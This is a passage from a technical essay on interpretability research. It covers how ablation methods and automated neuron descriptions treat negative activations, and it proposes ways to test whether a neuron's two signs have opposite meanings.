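| RoBERTa, 90% | 73.0 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| ViT, 90% | 80.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

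Peak ablation did the least damage to OPT and Mistral, but its lead over mean and zero ablation was small. In OPT the lead was about as large as the variation between the three selections of neurons. In ViT the three constants were statistically indistinguishable. At 90 percent, the order reversed in RoBERTa, and zero ablation kept the most answers correct. Resampling from random tokens was the best method for RoBERTa at that level when measured by the loss, which also counts how much probability the model gives to the right answer.

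So the best replacement depends on the model and on how much of it the researcher removes. Zero came close to the best constant in most of these tests because most of the neurons were centred on zero, so the results don't show that zero is a good choice for a neuron centred elsewhere. Resampling did heavy damage partly because the replacement values came from strange inputs, whereas researchers more often take them from another ordinary text.

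It isn't safe to treat the peak of a neuron's activation distribution as the value that means a feature is absent, either. If most of the texts are in English, a neuron that responds to English will have its peak at the "English" value. A neuron with one peak for text inside quotation marks and another for text outside them has no single resting state.

The results also don't carry over directly to neurons with activation functions. For a ReLU neuron that is usually off, the peak is 0, so peak and zero ablation are the same. GELU is nearly flat around its minimum, so pre-activations between −1 and −0.5 all give outputs between −0.17 and −0.15. If a GELU neuron's pre-activations mostly fall in that range, its peak lies near −0.17.

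### When the replacement makes a difference

Later comparisons suggest that the choice of replacement value matters most when a component's usual values are far from zero. The clearest case comes from vision transformers, some of which process a few extra "register" tokens that correspond to no part of the image. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) set the registers of one such model, DINOv3, to zero at every layer, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.0 to 25.4 percent. When they instead used the registers' average values, random noise with the same average and spread, or the registers from other images, accuracy stayed within about one point of the original.

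The model needed something that looked like a register, but hardly any of the image-specific information in it. Zero ablation alone would have suggested that this information mattered. Replacing the token that summarises the whole image with its average, though, reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent. However, setting a single neuron to zero is a much smaller disturbance than zeroing a register, which is a whole vector.

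*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compares zero and mean ablation in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical constructions, the researchers ablated the 1 percent of residual stream entries that responded most strongly and measured how much worse the model became at preferring grammatical sentences. In five models, the average activation was close to zero, and the effects of the two methods had correlations of 0.988 or more. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero.

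The choice of ablation also affected how much the selected entries stood out from random ones. With zero ablation, removing the selected entries lowered accuracy by 7.6 percent, and removing random entries lowered it by 1.7 percent. With mean ablation, the figures were 7.9 and 5.8 percent. The researchers describe their mean as taken over all units in all layers, so it may not have been a typical value for any particular unit. That could explain why mean ablation of random entries lowered accuracy so much.

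The most relevant comparison for the gated neurons of current models is in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026). They call zero an arbitrary value for a component and repeated their experiments with mean ablation as a check. In five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, they selected the neurons that seemed important for each of six tasks, such as addition and science questions. They then compared how much accuracy fell when they ablated these neurons with how much it fell when they ablated the same number of random ones.

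With one method of selecting neurons, the average difference was 49 percent of the model's original accuracy under both kinds of ablation. With another, it was 50 percent under zero ablation and 45 percent under mean ablation. Most of that gap came from the two Llama models, and for one of them the difference fell from 49 to 36 percent. The overall conclusions were the same under both kinds of ablation, but these experiments ablated hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, so differences for individual neurons could have averaged out.

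Results are mixed on whether ablating attention heads with zeros differs from ablating them with means. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five heads of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on a set of maths problems by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference smaller than the variation between samples. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a ranking of GPT-2 small's heads based on ablating them one at a time scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means.

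The type of test also matters. When Oskin removed the components that seemed responsible for a prediction, the prediction changed in 81 percent of cases with zeros, 74 percent with means and 75 percent with resampled values. When Oskin kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. Zeros do better in the second test partly because they also delete all the contributions that count against the prediction, so a zero here favors the prediction rather than representing an absence of evidence.

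### When zero can count as absence

For a ReLU neuron, an activation of zero is good evidence that a feature is absent if the neuron rarely outputs zero when the feature is present. How often it does so depends on the suppressing features. Suppose feature a occurs in 100 of 1,000 texts, always at full strength, and the neuron has pre-activation 2a − 3b − 0.5. If b accompanies a in 20 of those texts, the neuron outputs 0 for 920 texts, and only 2 percent of them contain a. If b accompanies a in 80 texts, the neuron outputs 0 for 980, and 8 percent of them contain a. Since a occurs in 10 percent of all texts, a zero in the second case is almost no evidence that a is absent.

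The neuron's highest-activating texts would look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to count how many texts known to contain the feature leave the neuron at zero. These texts should include faint examples of the feature, because the bias may keep the neuron at zero on them. For GELU and SiLU neurons, the researcher also has to separate the zeros by pre-activation before counting, and for gated neurons, by both sums. If the neuron's values have been centred or normalised, the count has to use the scale on which zero is claimed to mean absence.

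Passing this check doesn't show that an opposing feature is also absent. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever something lowers its pre-activation far enough, so its output is the same when only b is present as when neither feature is. If a unit can output negative values, a zero can rule out both ends of a scale, but only if inputs rarely contain both, because the two ends can cancel, as they do in the motion detector.

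## Describing and testing a neuron over its whole range of values

Checking whether a neuron's zeros mean that a feature is absent requires a candidate feature. For large networks, the candidate usually comes from an automated description, a short phrase such as "product reviews" that a program generates from samples of the neuron's activity. Many methods for generating these descriptions lose the neuron's negative values when choosing the samples or scoring the description.

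### Descriptions written from the highest activations

The best-known method comes from OpenAI. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the older GPT-2. GPT-4 was given passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It was then given the explanation and some new passages, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.151.

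This method loses the sign in two ways, because GPT-4 saw only the five passages with the highest activations and guessed values on a scale from 0 to 10. If a neuron's largest activation is 5, GELU's minimum of −0.17 would be about −0.3 on that scale, and the closest possible guess is 0. The lost negative values are small, but Kong and colleagues found that such values matter for grammar in a few neurons of other models.

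Correlation also doesn't depend on where zero lies. Guesses of 0, 0 and 10 correlate perfectly with real values of −3, −3 and 2, so even a perfect score can't show that zero means "neither".

High-scoring explanations can be wrong about positive values too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6 percent of neurons that GPT-4's own scoring rated as well explained. The explanations had a precision of 0.64 when used to predict when a neuron would be active, so about a third of the predicted activations didn't occur. In OpenAI's announcement of the method, Leike, Wu and colleagues warned that an explanation describes only a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

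Some later scores discard both the size and the sign of the activation. In one described by Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the internals of language models, a model judges whether a unit should be active on marked tokens. The score is the average of the model's success rates on active and inactive tokens. If "active" means above zero, tokens with activations of −3 and 0 both count as inactive.

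### Formulas with NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons by logical formulas in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They counted a neuron as on wherever its activation passed a threshold, and searched for the combination of concepts with AND, OR and NOT that best matched those places. The measure of fit was

overlap = (places where the neuron is on and the formula is true) / (places where either holds)

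Suppose a neuron is on at 100 places in a set of images. Water appears at 150 places, including 80 of the 100, so "water" has an overlap of 80/170, or 0.47. If 60 of the water places are rivers and the neuron is on at only 5 of them, "water AND NOT river" has an overlap of 75/115, or 0.65.

The NOT improves the fit because the neuron rarely exceeds the threshold on rivers. The overlap would be the same whether the neuron's value at a river was just under the threshold, exactly zero or strongly negative. A NOT therefore doesn't show that a concept suppresses the neuron. This may be why, when Hesse and colleagues tested patches based on such formulas, the patches suppressed neurons hardly more than random patches did.

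La Rosa and colleagues (2023) extended the method by dividing a neuron's activations into several ranges and finding a formula for each. This can show that weak activations have a different cause from strong ones. But for a ReLU neuron, the lowest range still goes no lower than zero unless the researcher uses pre-activations.

### Weighted concepts over the full range

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its highest activations. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and error on each ImageNet image. The table shows how much of the total change came from the images that activated the channel most:

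| Images included | First layer | Last block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A description based on the top 100 images (0.2 percent of the collection) would therefore cover 1.5 percent of a typical channel's effect. Because ResNet-50 uses ReLU, this is mainly evidence that small positive values matter, with little bearing on negative ones.

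Oikarinen and Weng then described each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ · P(concept 1) + w₂ · P(concept 2) + …

Each P is the probability that an image contains the concept, and it comes from human labels or from a model that matches images with text. A program fitted the weights to the neuron's activations on all the images in the fitting set. It first fitted weights for many concepts, then built a description of up to ten concepts by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the prediction.

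This formula could represent opposites or suppression, since a concept with a negative weight lowers the predicted value. But at each step the search tried only the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights. If it ranked them by signed weight, it would tend to pass over the negative ones. The formula as written also has no constant term, so it predicts zero for an image with none of the listed concepts, which assumes the third claim of the sign assumption instead of testing it.

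One neuron they describe responded to snowmobiles, skis and sleds at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower positive ones. The lower part of its positive range therefore has its own meaning, since dogs are neither the opposite of skiing nor a weak form of it. Another neuron responded to different kinds of bird in different ranges.

Oikarinen and Weng scored the descriptions by replacing neurons' real activations with the predicted ones. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods. They used different models to write and test the descriptions, because a single model could make the same mistake about a concept in both steps and still produce a high score.

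### Separate descriptions for positive and negative values

Neurons in current language models can have large negative activations, so ignoring negative values is harder to justify. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) produced separate descriptions for the positive and negative values of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron and sign, they collected the passages with the most extreme activations, had a language model propose 25 descriptions, and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's values on new passages.

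On a sample of 100 neurons, with one sign chosen at random for each, these descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. The model that predicted the activations had been trained on similar automated descriptions, which may have given them an advantage over the expert's. With a model that lacked this training, the automated descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's scored 0.34.

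Choi and colleagues say that a neuron's two signs are often related, giving the example of a "West/East coast" neuron. Its most negative activations are on passages that mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. Its most positive activations include passages about east coast beers, but also about ski routes in the Eastern Sierra, which is in California, so the neuron may respond to the word "eastern" more than to the east coast. It is still one of the more convincing examples of opposition in a gated neuron, though the researchers picked it because it was interesting and don't report how common such neurons are.

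We can't answer that question from the scores. Choi and colleagues tested each description on twenty passages with extreme activations of the relevant sign and five random passages, so both descriptions of a neuron that was positive for chess and negative for knitting could score perfectly. They also acknowledge that their descriptions may miss what a neuron does at less extreme values.

*GLUScope*, the tool that Gerstner and Schütze used on the "again" neuron, records the signs of the gate and the linear input separately. For every neuron in OLMo-7B, they counted how often each of the four sign combinations occurred in 20 million tokens and saved the 16 texts with the most extreme values for each combination. A single list of top activations for each sign would have missed the "again" texts, because their activations were too small.

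The public site shows only a few neurons, but anyone can generate more pages from the saved data. *NeuronScope* (2026), which is unrelated despite its name, writes several descriptions for a polysemantic neuron but begins with the passages that activate it most.

### Comparing whole distributions

A researcher can sort texts by concept and compare the neuron's full range of values for each one, instead of collecting extreme examples. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2026) for Gemma 2 2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, using texts labelled by news topic, emotion, part of speech and other categories. Their "neurons" are entries of the residual stream after the last layer, so the results apply to neurons only indirectly.

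They measured how well a unit separates k concepts with

D = √[(H(M) − average H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

Here fᵢ is the distribution of the unit's values for concept i, M is the average of these distributions, and H measures how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if every concept produces the same distribution and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

For four news topics, the average score was 0.37 for Gemma's own units and 0.71 for the latents of a large sparse autoencoder. The score depends only on overlap, so the position of zero doesn't affect it. In one plot, a unit's values run from about 120 to 240 across all four topics. A unit like this can carry information about the topic without ever being negative or near zero.

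Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove a concept from the model's activity. Setting the relevant units to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on the target news topic by 28 percentage points and on the other topics by 19. They then tried reducing each value according to how likely it was to come from the target topic:

new value = (1 − probability of the target topic) × old value

This lowered accuracy by 36 points on the target topic and by less than 1 point on the others. The result supports using a neuron's full distribution of values, but it doesn't test what the signs mean. Scaling values down also still moves them all towards zero. For example, if a neuron's values range from 120 to 240, halving a value of 180 gives 90, which the neuron never normally produces.

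### Three invented neurons

Together, these methods can test the sign assumption for a single neuron. The table shows the mean activations of three invented neurons. A and B are gated neurons, since a GELU neuron could never reach −0.8, and C is a ReLU neuron. The French texts are neutral in tone.

| Text | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neutral | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Complaint | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
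| French text | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Praise mixed with complaint | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

All three neurons have their highest activations on praise, so a description based only on those activations would be the same for each. The hypothesis to test is that each neuron's activation measures where a text falls on a scale from complaint to praise.

### Plotting, sampling and describing

The first step is to plot how often each value occurs in a large and varied collection of texts. For ReLU, GELU and SiLU neurons, the plot should also show the pre-activation, and for gated neurons, both weighted sums. C's activations cluster at zero, so its output can't have a negative end. A and B both have values well above and well below zero, so the plot can't show which of them has opposing ends.

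The next step is to sample texts at random from the top of the range, the bottom and a narrow band around zero. *Curve Detectors* used this kind of sampling for neuron 379. Samples from in between are also useful, because some neurons respond to different things at medium and strong activations. Cammarata found this while working on *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. He also found that negative pre-activations of ReLU neurons are often interpretable.

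A's lowest texts are complaints and B's are French. C has no lowest texts, since neutral texts, complaints and French all tie at zero.

Sampling can only find features that the collection contains. In a collection with no French, B's lowest texts would be neutral texts and complaints at about −0.1. Someone looking for the opposite of praise would notice the complaints and might stop searching.

Different people, or separate runs of a model, should then describe each sample without seeing the others, because someone who has just read a page of praise will look for its opposite in the next sample. Judges can compare the descriptions from the top and bottom of each neuron's range, along with decoy pairs that combine the top of one neuron's range with the bottom of another's. If they call the decoys opposites as often as the real pairs, their judgments are not evidence that the two ends of a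 neuron's range have opposite meanings.

A should pass this step, and B should fail because "praise" and "French" aren't opposites. The extremes may still be opposites despite a failure, because some opposites may be hard to put into words. A pass shows only that the extremes look like opposites, and the values between them may not follow the same scale.

### Predicting values below zero

A real scale should predict how negative the neuron's activation is, as well as whether it is negative. To check this, the researcher has people rate each text from −1 for complaint to 1 for praise without seeing the activations, then correlates the ratings with the activations.

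Using the whole range for this can be misleading. The table uses the five means above as its data points. On the two-ended scale, praise scores 1, complaint −1 and everything else 0. The one-ended scale is the same except that complaint also scores 0.

| Proposed scale | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise against complaint | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Praise only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

C has a correlation of 0.81 with the two-ended scale, even though it gives the same value for complaints and neutral texts. The correlation comes entirely from the positive side of the scale, but one that high could easily be mistaken for evidence of opposition.

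The researcher should therefore repeat the calculation using only texts with negative values. B's correlation on the two-ended scale then changes from 0.50 to −0.50, because its lowest value is for neutral French, not complaints. C has no negative activations to predict. For A, the calculation needs activations for individual complaints. If four complaints, ordered from mild to furious, give −0.3, −0.6, −1.0 and −1.3, the scale also predicts A's negative values.

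A low correlation in this range is weaker evidence than it looks, because the values vary less and so noise affects the correlation more. A high correlation may come from something else that tends to occur with complaints, such as the words "not" and "never".

### Adding the supposed opposite

The way to separate complaints from whatever accompanies them is to edit the texts. The researcher adds a complaint to a text and compares the neuron's value before and after, as Hesse and colleagues did by pasting patches into photographs. Adding an equally long neutral sentence serves as the control. If the edited texts behave like the group means, the changes are:

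| Edit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a complaint to praise | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Turn a neutral text into a complaint | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Translate a neutral text into French | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |

Complaints lower C's value only when praise has already raised it above zero. Someone who tested only neutral texts would conclude that complaints have no effect on C, and someone who tested only praise couldn't tell C from A.

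Some of the added complaints should also avoid the words "not" and "never", and some of the control sentences should contain them, as in "I will never go back to my old kettle".

These edits show that complaints lower A's value, but the edits alone can't show opposition, because French lowers B's value just as reliably and isn't the opposite of praise. Showing opposition requires combining the edits with the descriptions and the ratings.

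The third claim also doesn't hold for A in every text. A's value is close to zero for text that mixes praise with complaint, where both ends of the scale are present.

Part of this work can be automated. The Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes MAIA, a system that proposes inputs for a neuron, looks at the activations and designs new experiments in response. Its tools can generate and edit images.

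### Changing one sign at a time

The steps so far show what makes the neuron negative, but not whether its negative values affect the model's predictions. To test this, the researcher sets the negative activations to zero and measures how much worse the model predicts each kind of text. The researcher then repeats the test, setting only the positive activations to zero. In a gated neuron, the researcher has to change the final product, because changing the gate affects both signs.

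If the negative values matter, clamping A should make the model worse on complaints and clamping B should make it worse on French. Clamping C changes nothing, so any effect would point to a mistake in the code. B's value for a neutral text is −0.1, so −0.1 is a better replacement than zero for its lower values.

Damage to predictions doesn't prove opposition, because B's negative values can be just as useful as A's. The network may also use the negative values even when removing them does no damage, since other neurons may carry the same information.

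A more demanding experiment is to hold the neuron at −0.8 while the model continues a neutral text. For A, the continuation should become a recognisable complaint, as it did with the sentiment unit. But one neuron among hundreds of thousands may be too weak to have a visible effect, and pushing it far beyond its normal range could disrupt the model for other reasons.

### Reading the output weights

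The last step is to read the neuron's output weights by calculating their direct effect on next-token scores, as Gurnee and colleagues did for GPT-2. Suppose each unit of A's activation raises the score of "excellent" by 2 and lowers that of "refund" by 2. At 0.9, A raises the score of "excellent" by 1.8. At −0.8, it raises that of "refund" by 1.6, which fits a scale from praise to complaint. Positive values of B might instead lower the score of the French word "est", in which case its negative values would make French more likely.

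Checking the weights also helps researchers avoid mistaking a sign convention for a finding. If the signs of A's linear input and output weights were both flipped, A would be negative for praise but have the same effect on the model.

Direct effects are most informative near the end of a network, where few later layers remain. They can be misleading if the neuron writes to the same direction it reads. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) compares the input and output weights of neurons in GPT-2 and GPT-J, and finds that some erase information from the residual stream and others preserve it. If an erasing neuron reads the direction for "excellent", it activates when praise is already in the stream and then lowers the score of "excellent". Its output weights alone would suggest that it responds to criticism.
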